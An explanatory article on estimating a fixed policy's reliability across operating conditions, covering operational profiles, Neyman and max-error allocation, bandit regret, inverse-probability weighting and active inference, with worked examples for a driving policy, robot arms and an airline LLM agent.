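# Contextual bandits and active learning for estimating how reliable a policy is across operating conditions

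## What does it mean to estimate a policy's reliability across operating conditions?

A policy is a fixed decision rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Examples include the controller of a robot arm, the software that steers a car, and a language-model agent that handles airline bookings. Few policies work equally well everywhere. A car that drives safely on a clear day may leave its lane in snow, and a robot that can pick up a block from one corner of a table may miss it in another. Estimating a policy's reliability across operating conditions means using a limited number of test runs to measure how often it fails in the settings where it may have to act.

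Test runs are limited because each one takes time, and on a public road a failed run can also hurt someone. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran a robot arm through every valid configuration of three simple tabletop tasks, a total of 2,331 runs. At roughly a minute each, those runs add up to nearly forty hours of work, even though the team varied only three things about the scene. Contextual bandits and active learning are two families of methods that use earlier results to choose the next test, so that a given number of runs yields a better estimate. The policy stays fixed throughout because the aim is to measure it, not to improve it.

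### Conditions, trials and the operational profile

An operating condition is a setting in which the policy may have to act, described by a value for each of one or more factors. Liao and colleagues used three factors: the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table's height (three values) and the camera's viewpoint (three values). These factors give 1,089 combinations, of which 804 were physically possible for each of the first two tasks. Most of the examples below use far coarser conditions, such as "rain".

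A trial is one run of the policy in one condition. Its outcome may be a score, such as partial credit for a robot that reaches an object without grasping it, but most of the theory assumes plain success or failure. *Sequential Designs with Application in Software Engineering* (Wu, 2013) models each test as a Bernoulli variable, a coin flip with a fixed but unknown bias. The failure probability $p_i$ is the chance that a trial in condition $i$ fails, and reliability in that condition is $1 - p_i$.

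Some systems vary more than others when a trial is repeated under the same conditions. Liao and colleagues saw their robot behave much the same way each time they repeated a configuration, so they treated its randomness as negligible and tested each configuration once. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) note that a language-model agent may pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next, so a tester has to repeat trials to learn its reliability.

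A second source of variation is that a broad condition covers different situations. "Rain", for example, includes both drizzle and downpour. Suppose five-sixths of rainy trips are in drizzle, where the policy fails 2% of the time, and one-sixth are in a downpour, where it fails 50% of the time. The overall failure rate in rain is then 10%, although no single trip has that risk. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class of inputs homogeneous if all of its members succeed or all of them fail, and they point out that practical classes rarely meet that standard. A tester therefore has to sample each class repeatedly, and the resulting failure rate for a condition doesn't show how risk varies within it.

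The operational profile is the share of deployment $w_i$ that falls in each condition $i$, with the shares summing to one. Testers usually take the shares as known and the failure probabilities as unknown, because the shares are much easier to learn. For example, a tester can use weather records and traffic counts to estimate how often cars meet snow without running a single trial. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, make the same assumption for classifiers, because unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain and can be counted to find each group's share, while every true label may take an expert's time.

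People disagree about how safe that assumption is. According to *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013), it is difficult or impossible to know the exact profile before release. But John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, says in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that usage data generally exists somewhere on the business side of a company, and that a profile with errors is much better than none.

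### A running example

Suppose a driving policy operates under four conditions, with the shares and true failure probabilities below. A trial is one trip, and it counts as a failure if a safety driver has to take over. The tester knows the shares and has to estimate the failure probabilities.

| Condition | Share of deployment $w_i$ | Failure probability $p_i$ | Product $w_i p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
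| Clear day | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Night | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Snow | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| All trips | 1.00 | | 0.061 |

### Four things a tester might want to know

"How reliable is the policy?" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one can be badly wrong for another.

The most common meaning is the average failure rate in deployment,

$$P = \sum_i w_i\, p_i = 0.007 + 0.020 + 0.024 + 0.010 = 0.061.$$

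A trip picked at random from deployment fails with probability 6.1%, so an operator who plans 10,000 trips should expect about 610 takeovers: 240 at night, 200 in rain, 100 in snow and 70 on clear days. Night driving accounts for the most takeovers, but snow is the most dangerous condition per trip, since the car fails on half of its trips in snow. An operator can't work out the failure rate in snow from the overall rate alone.

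A tester may instead want the failure rate in every condition, here 0.01, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. Liao and colleagues chose this target. They argue that a single success rate oversimplifies a policy's performance, and that the usual robot evaluation has fewer than 15 runs per task, which can by chance fall in easy or hard parts of the space. With this target, an estimation error in snow matters as much as one on a clear day. The target doesn't depend on the operational profile, so the tester doesn't need to settle whether anyone can know that profile.

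Someone deciding whether a system could ever be dangerous may care only about the worst condition, which is snow, with $\max_i p_i = 0.50$. This maximum also doesn't depend on the shares.

Finally, a tester may want to find the reliable region, the set of conditions in which the failure probability is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the region consists of clear days and rain, which make up 90% of deployment, and an operator could restrict the car to them. Estimates need to be most precise for conditions whose failure probability is close to the threshold. Rain, at 0.10, is the closest, so an imprecise estimate could wrongly exclude it. Snow needs less precision because it is excluded whether its failure probability is 0.4 or 0.6.

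These targets call for different trials. Baharav, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Function Evaluation via Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a neat way to see why: ask how much the final answer moves when the estimate for one condition is off by a little. For the average, the derivative of $P$ with respect to $p_i$ is just $w_i$. An error of 0.05 in the clear-day rate shifts the average by 0.035, while the same error in snow shifts it by 0.001. For the worst condition the derivative is one for snow and zero for everything else, so once the tester has identified snow as the worst, further trials elsewhere add nothing. (The best split of trials also depends on how much outcomes vary within each condition, which nobody knows before testing starts.)

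A tester who confuses the targets can miss a policy's trouble in snow. Suppose the tester runs 100 trips drawn at random from deployment, which is a sound way to estimate the average. But the chance that none of the trips meets snow is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, and the chance that none fails in snow is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

### Origins in software testing

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone tested a learned driving policy. A nontrivial program has too many possible inputs to test them all, so they had to infer its reliability from a sample, and the sample had to be related to how people would use the program. *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling*, a survey by Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi, defines software reliability as the probability of fault-free operation over a specified period in a specified environment. Wu leaves out the time period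 and defines it as the probability of a correct result on a single use chosen at random according to the operational profile. You can convert between the two if successive uses are independent. For example, the driving policy has a reliability of 0.939 on a single trip, so its chance of completing ten trips without a failure is $0.939^{10}$, or 53%.

Gokhale and colleagues describe two early estimators. In Nelson's model the tester draws $n$ inputs at random according to the operational profile, counts $f$ failures, and estimates reliability as $1 - f/n$. The random draw takes care of the weighting. Brown and Lipow, in 1975, divided the inputs into classes and did the weighting afterwards. If $n_i$ tests from class $i$ produce $f_i$ failures, the estimate is

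$$\hat{R} = 1 - \sum_i w_i \frac{f_i}{n_i}.$$

If a tester runs 100 trials in each of the four driving conditions and sees exactly the expected number of failures (1, 10, 30 and 50), the raw failure rate is 91 out of 400, or about 23%. That is nearly four times the true average of 6.1%, which Brown and Lipow's formula recovers. There would be little point in choosing test conditions cleverly without this weighting, because it lets a tester study snow far more often than drivers meet it and still report an unbiased average.

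Musa, who managed software at Bell Labs in 1973 under pressure to deliver reliable programs faster, allocated tests roughly in proportion to use, with adjustments for critical operations. In an example adapted from an AT&T call-forwarding service, processing fax calls made up 17% of use, so it received 85 of the 500 test cases. Later researchers used test results to adjust the allocation. *How to test software for optimal software reliability assessment* treats the task as a problem in adaptive control, and Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental study of adaptive testing for software reliability assessment*, studied testing that uses feedback to reduce the variance of the estimate. In Wu's Bayesian approach, the tester starts with a belief about each class and revises it after every test. In 2022, Baharav and colleagues described this line of work as a special case of a bandit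 problem.

The same ideas apply to neural networks, though less easily. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out that ordinary test accuracy is already the simplest kind of reliability estimate, and that it relies on the seldom-checked assumption that the test set represents real use. It adds that older methods did not account for the enormous input spaces of neural networks, or for how easily small changes to an input can cause errors.

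Software testers also distinguished between looking for failures and measuring how often they happen. Hamlet and Taylor observe that a tester looking for failures should use unusual inputs, but that only tests that mimic daily use can give confidence in daily performance. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury are mostly looking for failures. They replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent on 70 airline customer-service scenarios and scored each scenario by how much harm a failure would do, so an irreversible payment counted for more than a read-only lookup. With 50 trials, their adaptive method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. This is a large improvement in finding serious failures, but it doesn't measure what fraction of an airline's customers the agent will fail.

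### Bandits, regret and active learning

The multi-armed bandit is named after a gambler facing several slot machines that look alike but pay out at different rates. In each round, the gambler pulls one arm and sees what that machine pays, but learns nothing about the others. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the resulting tension between exploration, trying arms to learn about them, and exploitation, pulling the arm that looks best so far. The original application was designing medical trials that would produce useful data while harming patients as little as possible, and testing a car on real roads poses a similar problem.

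The usual measure of success is cumulative regret, the total reward the gambler loses by not pulling the best arm every time. If $\mu_a$ is the average reward of arm $a$, $a^*$ is the best arm and $a_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

*Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (2024) notes that the aim is to keep this sum low, not to learn the reward of every arm. That aim suits a tester badly. Suppose the arms are the four driving conditions and a trial earns a reward of one whenever it uncovers a failure. Snow is then the best arm, and each clear-day trial adds 0.49 to the regret. A tester who divides 100 trials evenly among the conditions has a regret of 27.25. One who runs all 100 in snow has no regret but learns nothing about the conditions that make up 98% of deployment. Rewarding successes instead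 would send the trials to clear days. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by redefining regret as the amount by which the final estimate's variance exceeds what a tester who knew each condition's variability could have achieved. This is one form of estimation regret.

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, called the context, before choosing an arm. For example, a news site knows a reader's location before it picks a headline to show. No single headline is best for everyone, so the learner looks for a good rule for choosing an arm based on the context. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) therefore defines regret against the best such rule instead of the best arm. Bandit researchers also call this rule a "policy", but it decides what to test, while the policy under test drives the car. Context is useful to a tester because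 conditions resemble one another, so the tester can learn something about rainy nights from results in rain and results at night, before anyone has driven on a rainy night.

Active learning comes from a different tradition and has no reward to maximize. A learner with many unlabelled examples and a small budget for labels chooses the examples whose labels would teach it the most. Liao and colleagues call the counterpart in evaluation active testing. The tester fits a statistical model to the trials so far, uses it to predict performance in untried conditions, and runs the next trial where the result should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. This method treats a failure and a success the same if they are equally informative. Basic active learning doesn't account for the greater harm a failure can do on a real road.

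## How does choosing test conditions become a contextual bandit problem?

To use a bandit algorithm, a tester has to define the arms, the context and the reward. There are at least four ways to do this for a fixed policy.

| Who chooses | Arm | Context | Reward | What the tester estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester picks the condition | A condition, such as snow | None, or known features of each condition | Reduction in estimation error | Failure rate, overall or per condition |
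| Conditions arrive by themselves and the tester responds | Test or skip, or which version to run | The condition that has arrived | Gain in accuracy, less the cost of a trial | Failure rate per condition, or the difference between versions |
| The tester designs a data-collecting policy | An action open to the policy under test | What the policy observes | Outcome of the action | The policy's average outcome |
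| The tester looks for failures | A condition, or a change to a test input | Features of the input, or progress so far | A failure found, or a stand-in for one | Nothing directly, unless the tester reweights the results |

### The tester chooses the condition

In a simulator or on a test track, a tester can produce snow on demand. Each condition is then an arm, and a good trial is one that makes the final estimate more precise. Yu and colleagues turn this into a reward. Suppose the tester has run $n_i$ trials in condition $i$, and a single outcome there has variance $\sigma_i^2$. The weighted average failure rate then has variance $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2/n_i$, and one more trial in condition $i$ lowers it by

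$$\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i} - \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i+1} = \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i(n_i+1)}.$$

For pass-or-fail outcomes, $\sigma_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$. (Yu and colleagues use $p_i$ for the share of deployment, which is $w_i$ here.) If the tester has run ten trials in each of the four driving conditions, the reward for the next trial is 44 millionths on a clear day, 33 in rain, 12 at night and 0.9 in snow. A clear day has the highest reward because clear days make up 70% of deployment, even though the car rarely fails on them. After two more clear-day trials, the reward for another falls to 31 millionths, and rain becomes the better choice.

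Unlike a slot machine's average payout, which stays the same however often the gambler plays, this reward shrinks with every trial. The tester also can't observe the reward directly. A trial shows only whether the car failed, so the tester has to estimate $\sigma_i^2$ from the outcomes, and early estimates can be badly wrong. For example, ten clear-day trials have a 90% chance of all succeeding, which would make the sample variance zero. A tester who relied on that estimate would never test on clear days again. Practical allocation algorithms guard against this, for example by adding a margin for uncertainty to each estimated variance.

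Early mistakes do less damage in allocating trials than in playing slot machines. A gambler can't recover the money lost on a bad machine, but the precision of an estimate depends only on the final number of trials in each condition. A tester who starts with too many night trials can run fewer later and still reach the best split, as long as the trials already run at night don't exceed the number in that split.

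Choosing test conditions becomes a contextual bandit problem when the tester uses known features of each condition, such as darkness or a wet road, as well as the results of earlier trials. The setup described so far has no context because the tester uses only those results.

### Conditions arrive by themselves

On public roads, the weather determines the condition, and the tester sees it before deciding whether to test. *Active Cost-aware Labeling of Streaming Data* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2023) studies this decision. In each round, an input of one of $K$ types arrives. The learner may pay a cost $B$ to observe an outcome, and must then estimate the average for that type. The total loss is the money spent on tests plus the sum of the errors in the estimates.

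Cai and Kandasamy's rule is to test whenever the uncertainty about the type exceeds $(B/M)^{1/3}$, where $M$ is the number of times the type has arrived. Uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the number of tests, so the number of tests grows as $(M/B)^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In 10,000 trips, the driving policy would meet clear weather about 7,000 times and snow about 200 times. Clear weather arrives 35 times as often as snow, but the rule tests it only about 11 times as often. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the rule's worst-case loss by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In a city with two snowy days a year, a tester who skips a chance to test in snow may not get another soon.

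The tester may instead choose which version of the software to run. In *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* (2025), units arrive one at a time, and the experimenter assigns each to treatment or control, sometimes after seeing some of its characteristics. For a car, the units are trips, the characteristics include the weather, and the two options are the old and new software. Each trip reveals the outcome for only one version, and the tester wants to know the average difference in outcomes between the two. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) points out that such an experiment is a contextual bandit in which the "action" is the treatment and the "policy" is the probability of giving it to a subject with certain characteristics.

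### The policy under test is itself a bandit policy

Some policies observe a context, pick one action from a short list, and get one outcome. Suppose an airline's software agent answers each complaint with either a rebooking or a refund. Let $\pi_1(a \mid x)$ be the probability that it picks action $a$ for customer $x$. The tester can't choose the customers, but can temporarily let another rule, the data-collecting policy $\pi_e$, answer them. This policy might offer refunds more often than the agent would. (The driving policy doesn't fit this set-up, because a trip involves thousands of decisions and each one affects what the car meets next.)

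The data now show how often $\pi_e$ fails, while the tester wants to know how often $\pi_1$ would. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for the difference. Let $F_t$ be 1 if trial $t$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate after $T$ trials is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_1(A_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_e(A_t \mid x_t)}\,F_t,$$

so an action that the tester took half as often as the agent would have counts double. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits the method to Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952.

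To see why the estimate is unbiased, let $q(a,x)$ be the chance that action $a$ fails for customer $x$, and average one term of the sum over the tester's possible choices for that customer:

$$\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_1(a \mid x)}{\pi_e(a \mid x)}\,q(a,x) = \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid x)\,q(a,x).$$

The data-collecting policy's probabilities cancel, which leaves the agent's own failure rate for that customer. Averaging over customers gives its overall failure rate. The cancellation requires $\pi_e$ to be above zero wherever $\pi_1$ is. If the tester never offers a refund, the sum omits failed refunds no matter how much data the tester collects.

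Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, derive the variance of such estimates. For pass-or-fail outcomes, and ignoring differences between customers, a single term has variance

$$\sum_a \frac{\pi_1(a)^2\,q_a}{\pi_e(a)} - P^2.$$

Because $\pi_e$ is in the denominator, the estimate becomes noisy when the tester seldom tries an action that the agent takes often or that fails often. Suppose the agent rebooks 90% of customers, with a 1% failure rate, and refunds the other 10%, with a 25% failure rate. Its overall failure rate is 3.4%. To reach a standard error of one percentage point, a tester who follows the agent's own choices needs about 328 trials. A tester who offers refunds to only 1% of customers needs about 2,570, because each failed refund counts as ten failures. A tester who offers refunds to 36% of customers needs about 184.

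Wan and colleagues note that running a policy is not always the best way to measure it. The variance of the estimate is lowest when the data-collecting policy $\pi_e(a)$ is proportional to $\pi_1(a)\sqrt{r_a^2+\sigma_a^2}$, where $\pi_1$ is the policy being measured and $r_a$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are the mean and variance of the outcome of action $a$. (Their paper prints this without the square root, but minimising their variance formula requires it.) To compare a policy with a baseline $\pi_0$ when nothing is known about the outcomes, they recommend making $\pi_e(a)$ proportional to $|\pi_1(a)-\pi_0(a)|$, so actions that both policies take equally often get no trials. They also add a safety constraint that limits how far the data-collecting policy may fall below the baseline.

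A good predictive model can take out much of the noise. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, reweight the model's errors instead of the raw outcomes. Applied to $n$ possible car trips, their method has a model predict the outcome $f(X_i)$ of each trip from its weather and route. The tester then runs trip $i$ with probability $\pi(X_i)$. If $\xi_i$ is 1 for a trip that takes place and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

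$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) + \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right).$$

Since $\xi_i/\pi(X_i)$ averages to one, the predictions cancel on average and the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. A poor model still makes the estimate less precise, because the variance includes the average of $(Y-f(X))^2\,(1/\pi(X)-1)$. If the tester runs a kind of trip only 1% of the time, its squared error is multiplied by 99. Zrnic and Candès therefore set $\pi(X)$ in proportion to the model's estimated error. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), the method can give very noisy estimates when these error estimates are wrong, which may happen when test conditions differ from the training data. For example, the model's predictions for black ice could be far off while its estimated error there is small.

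Testers who compare versions of a policy can sometimes avoid reweighting. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (Wen, 2026) lets versions share a trial whenever they would take the same action in the same context. If two fixed versions would take different actions for 5% of customers, getting 1,000 results for each version takes about 1,050 trials instead of 2,000. The number of trials grows as the versions' actions differ more often, but this doesn't bias either version's results.

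### The reward is a failure found

A tester looking for failures can reward the bandit for each failed test. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) did this with an image classifier. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that shouldn't change the answer, so it works even when nobody knows the right answer. The arms were seven changes, such as blurring the image or turning it upside down, and the context was 512 numbers describing the image. The reward was one if the changed image got a different answer from the original. The classifier's accuracy was 96.6% on unchanged images, 72.9% after randomly chosen changes and 54.0% after changes chosen by the bandit. The 54.0% mostly reflects how well the bandit chose changes that cause errors, so it isn't a good estimate of the classifier's accuracy in ordinary use. For example, turning an image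 upside down caused errors 51% of the time, but users rarely take upside-down photos.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used Thompson sampling to search for failures. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate, based on any trials so far and on features such as whether the scenario involves a payment. At each step, it draws a random value from every distribution, multiplies it by the harm a failure would do, and runs the scenario with the largest product. Scenarios with few trials have wide distributions, so the values drawn for them are sometimes high enough that the algorithm runs them. The paper's cost figures imply that about 44 of 50 trials chosen this way failed, compared with 22 of 50 when the trials were spread evenly across scenarios. They warn against treating a scenario with few trials as verified safe.

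In processor fuzzing, which runs large numbers of varied programs on a chip design to expose flaws, the reward may be a proxy for failure. *ReFuzz* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used test programs from earlier processors as arms and rewarded each one for reaching parts of the new design's logic that no test had reached before. The context was the share of the logic covered so far, which greatly affected how much a program could add. One program added 4.99% when coverage was 55%, but only 0.06% when it was 70%. The method found three new security vulnerabilities and two other bugs. However, its reward is a poor measure of reliability in use because it gives equal weight to circuits that run constantly and circuits that hardly ever run.

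Finding failures and estimating the failure rate are conflicting aims even without a bandit. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, van Deursen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick the tasks that looked hardest from a benchmark of 500 programming problems. The coding agent under test failed 53.0% of those tasks, compared with 27.4% of a random selection. The 27.4% is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on the whole benchmark, and the 53.0% is nearly twice as high.

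Suppose a car makes 98% of its trips on clear days and 2% in snow, with failure probabilities of 1% and 50%, respectively. Its true failure rate is $0.98 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.5$, or about 2%. If a tester looking for failures picks snow with probability 0.9, then 100 trials will produce an expected 45 failures in snow and 0.1 on clear days. The raw failure rate would be about 45%, more than 20 times the true rate.

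Because the tester knows the selection probabilities, inverse-probability weighting can correct for the oversampling of snow. Each snow failure gets a weight of $0.02/0.9$, or 0.022, and each clear-day failure a weight of $0.98/0.1$, or 9.8. The expected total is $45 \times 0.022 + 0.1 \times 9.8$, or about 2 weighted failures in 100 trials, which matches the true rate. Any single estimate may still be far off. About 90% of the time, no clear-day trial fails and the estimate is near 1%. One clear-day failure raises it to about 11%.

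Brown and Lipow weighted each condition's observed failure rate by its share of deployment. This works if the tester fixes the number of trials in each condition in advance, but it can be biased if the number depends on the results. Suppose a car fails in snow half the time, and the tester runs a second snow trial only if the first one fails. The observed failure rate is zero when the first trial succeeds and averages 0.75 when it fails, so the overall average is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Weighting by selection probabilities avoids this bias, provided the tester uses the probability that applied at the time of each choice and never lets it reach zero for a condition that occurs in deployment. An algorithm that always picks the highest-scoring condition gives every other condition a probability of zero. One remedy is to draw one trial in ten at random from the operational profile, which keeps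 every weight at ten or below.

### Why maximising reward gives a poor estimate

A standard bandit algorithm runs as few trials as it can on arms that look worse than the best one. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, explain that in $n$ trials, a good reward-maximising algorithm tests an inferior arm a number of times proportional to $\log n$, while an algorithm that estimates every arm's average has to test each one a number of times proportional to $n$. This is because the squared error for arm $i$ is roughly $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its rewards and $n_i$ is the number of times it is tested. The error shrinks as $1/n$ if the arm gets a fixed proportion of the trials, but only as $1/\log n$ if it gets logarithmically many.

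Suppose that, in the four-condition driving example, an algorithm rewarded for each failure ends up testing mostly in snow and tests clear days only $5 \log n$ times in $n$ trials. That is 46 clear-day trials out of 10,000, and only 58 out of 100,000. Clear days alone would contribute a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point to the estimated average failure rate after 10,000 trials, and 0.9 after 100,000. An error of that size matters because the true average is only 6.1%. With a quarter of the first 10,000 trials on clear days, that contribution would have been 0.14 points.

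Reweighting makes this worse. For the count to grow as $5 \log n$, the chance of testing a clear day at trial $t$ has to fall as $5/t$, so the weight on a clear-day failure grows in proportion to $t$. As trials accumulate, the variance that clear days add to the reweighted estimate levels off at about $w^2p/10$, or 0.00049, instead of shrinking toward zero. This corresponds to a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

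Even the number of trials each condition gets is hard to predict. *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) proves that any algorithm with near-optimal worst-case regret must, on some problems, give an arm a number of trials whose spread across runs is proportional to the total number of trials. Two teams testing the same car with the same algorithm could therefore collect very different amounts of evidence about rain, whereas rotating through the conditions would give both teams the same number of trials in each.

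## How should trials be divided among a few known conditions?

Suppose a tester has 400 trials to divide among the four driving conditions and already knows how much outcomes vary within each one. The best split under this assumption is called the oracle allocation. Real testers don't know the variation in advance, so practical methods try to approach this split. The oracle allocation depends on whether the tester wants a good estimate of the average failure rate or of the failure rate in every condition.

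### The best split for the average

With $n_i$ trials in condition $i$, the estimated average has variance $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2/n_i$. If we treat $n_i$ as continuous, extra trials in condition $i$ lower this variance at the rate $w_i^2\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$. At the best split the rate is the same in every condition, because otherwise the tester could gain by moving a trial from a condition with a low rate to one with a high rate. So $n_i$ has to be proportional to $w_i\sigma_i$, which for $n$ trials in total gives

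$$n_i = n\,\frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j}, \qquad V_{\min} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_j w_j\sigma_j\Big)^2 .$$

This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. For pass-or-fail outcomes, $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$.

| Condition | $w_i$ | $\sigma_i$ | $w_i\sigma_i$ | Neyman trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.70 | 0.099 | 0.0696 | 158 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.0600 | 136 |
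| Night | 0.08 | 0.458 | 0.0367 | 83 |
| Snow | 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.0100 | 23 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.1763 | 400 |

With Neyman allocation, the standard error of the average is $0.1763/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.0088. If the tester instead drew 400 trips at random from deployment, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.061 \times 0.939/400}$, or 0.0120. Random sampling would need about 737 trips to match Neyman allocation.

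Some of this gain requires no knowledge of the variances. The tester can fix the numbers of trials at 280, 80, 32 and 8, in proportion to each condition's share of deployment, so that the number of trips in snow no longer depends on chance. This lowers the standard error to 0.0108. Carpentier and Munos (2012) note in *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Monte-Carlo integration of Differentiable functions* that proportional allocation is never worse than random sampling, apart from rounding.

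The formula rarely gives whole numbers, so Yu and colleagues give each new trial to the condition with the largest $w_i^2\sigma_i^2/(n_i(n_i+1))$, the reward derived in the previous section. This one-step rule gives the best whole-number split at every budget. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) point out that it is the same as the Huntington–Hill method for allocating seats in the US Congress. They also extend it to unequal costs. If a trial in condition $i$ costs $c_i$, the number of trials there should be proportional to $w_i\sigma_i/\sqrt{c_i}$. Quadrupling the cost of a condition's trials therefore halves their number relative to the other conditions.

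The exact split matters less than one might expect. If $q_i$ is the fraction of trials that condition $i$ receives and $q_i^*$ is the Neyman fraction, then

$$\frac{V}{V_{\min}} - 1 = \sum_i \frac{(q_i - q_i^*)^2}{q_i}.$$

Moving 40 trials from clear days to snow raises the variance by only 10%. Moving 150 leaves clear days with eight trials and makes the variance more than eight times as large, because $q_i$ is in the denominator. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) finds the same pattern in experiments with two groups, where a given mistake does the most harm when one group is barely sampled. A tester can therefore work with rough estimates of the variances, as long as every important condition gets enough trials.

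### The best split for every condition

Antos, Grover and Szepesvári (2009), in *Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a factory that inspects the output of several machines and wants an equally good quality estimate for each. Their goal is to minimise the largest squared error, $\max_i \sigma_i^2/n_i$. If one condition had a larger error than the rest, the tester could improve matters by giving it a trial from another condition, so at the best split all the errors are equal:

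$$n_i = n\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

For the driving policy, the variances are 0.0099, 0.09, 0.21 and 0.25, and the 400 trials divide into about 7, 64, 150 and 179. This split does not depend on the shares of deployment. Antos and colleagues justify minimising the largest error with the case of someone who must predict the outcome in a condition drawn from an unknown profile. Doing so protects against the least favourable profile, so the rule suits a tester who distrusts the usage data.

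The table compares five ways to spend the 400 trials. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Plan | Clear, rain, night, snow | Error of the average | Largest error in any condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trips from deployment | about 280, 80, 32, 8 | 1.20 | about 18 |
| Fixed in proportion to deployment | 280, 80, 32, 8 | 1.08 | 18 |
| Equal | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.99 | 5.0 |
| Neyman | 158, 136, 83, 23 | 0.88 | 10.4 |
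| Max-error rule | 7, 64, 150, 179 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The max-error rule estimates reliability in snow almost three times as precisely as Neyman allocation does, but it estimates the average less accurately than random trips do, because it assigns only seven trials to clear days, which make up 70% of deployment. Equal division estimates both fairly well, so it is a reasonable default for a tester who hasn't settled on a target.

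A tester who mainly wants the average can also improve the snow estimate with little loss of precision in the average. Morikawa and colleagues warn that a plan built around one average may assign few trials to small groups that matter for safety, and they recommend a minimum number of trials for each. If the tester reserves 50 trials for snow and divides the other 350 by Neyman's rule, the standard error in snow falls from 10.4 points to 7.1, while that of the average rises from 0.88 to 0.90.

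### Learning the variances while testing

Both rules need the $\sigma_i$, which the tester has to estimate from the same 400 trials. The simplest method is explore-then-commit. In Yu and colleagues' version, the tester uses a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget as a pilot, divides it equally among the conditions, and computes the sample variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$ in each. The remaining trials go one at a time to the condition with the largest $w_i^2\hat\sigma_i^2/(n_i(n_i+1))$, with $\hat\sigma_i^2$ kept fixed after the pilot. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the tester would run 20 pilot trials of the driving policy in each condition and allocate the other 320 by this rule.

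A pilot followed by Neyman allocation beats equal division only if the pilot is long enough to estimate the variances usefully and the variances differ enough. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) works out when this happens, using the sum of the squared errors over all conditions as the measure. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the driving policy's variances differ enough that nine pilot trials per condition would suffice.

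Pass-or-fail outcomes don't follow a bell curve, and where failures are rare, a condition can pass every pilot trial. As mentioned earlier, its sample variance is then zero, so it gets no more trials. With a pilot of seven trials per condition, the car passes every clear-day trial with probability $0.99^7$, or about 93%. The tester then estimates a clear-day failure rate of 0% with an apparent standard error of zero. Yet a car that failed on a third of its clear-day trips would still pass all seven trials about 6% of the time.

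Lengthening the pilot only slowly reduces the chance of seeing no clear-day failure, which is still 91% with nine trials, 82% with 20 and 61% with 50.

This zero-variance problem also makes the estimated failure rate too low on average. In the 7% of cases where a clear-day pilot trial fails, the condition looks highly variable, so the tester runs most of the remaining trials there, and those trials lower the estimate again. In the other 93%, the estimate stays at zero. The average clear-day estimate would be about 0.1%, although the true rate is 1%.

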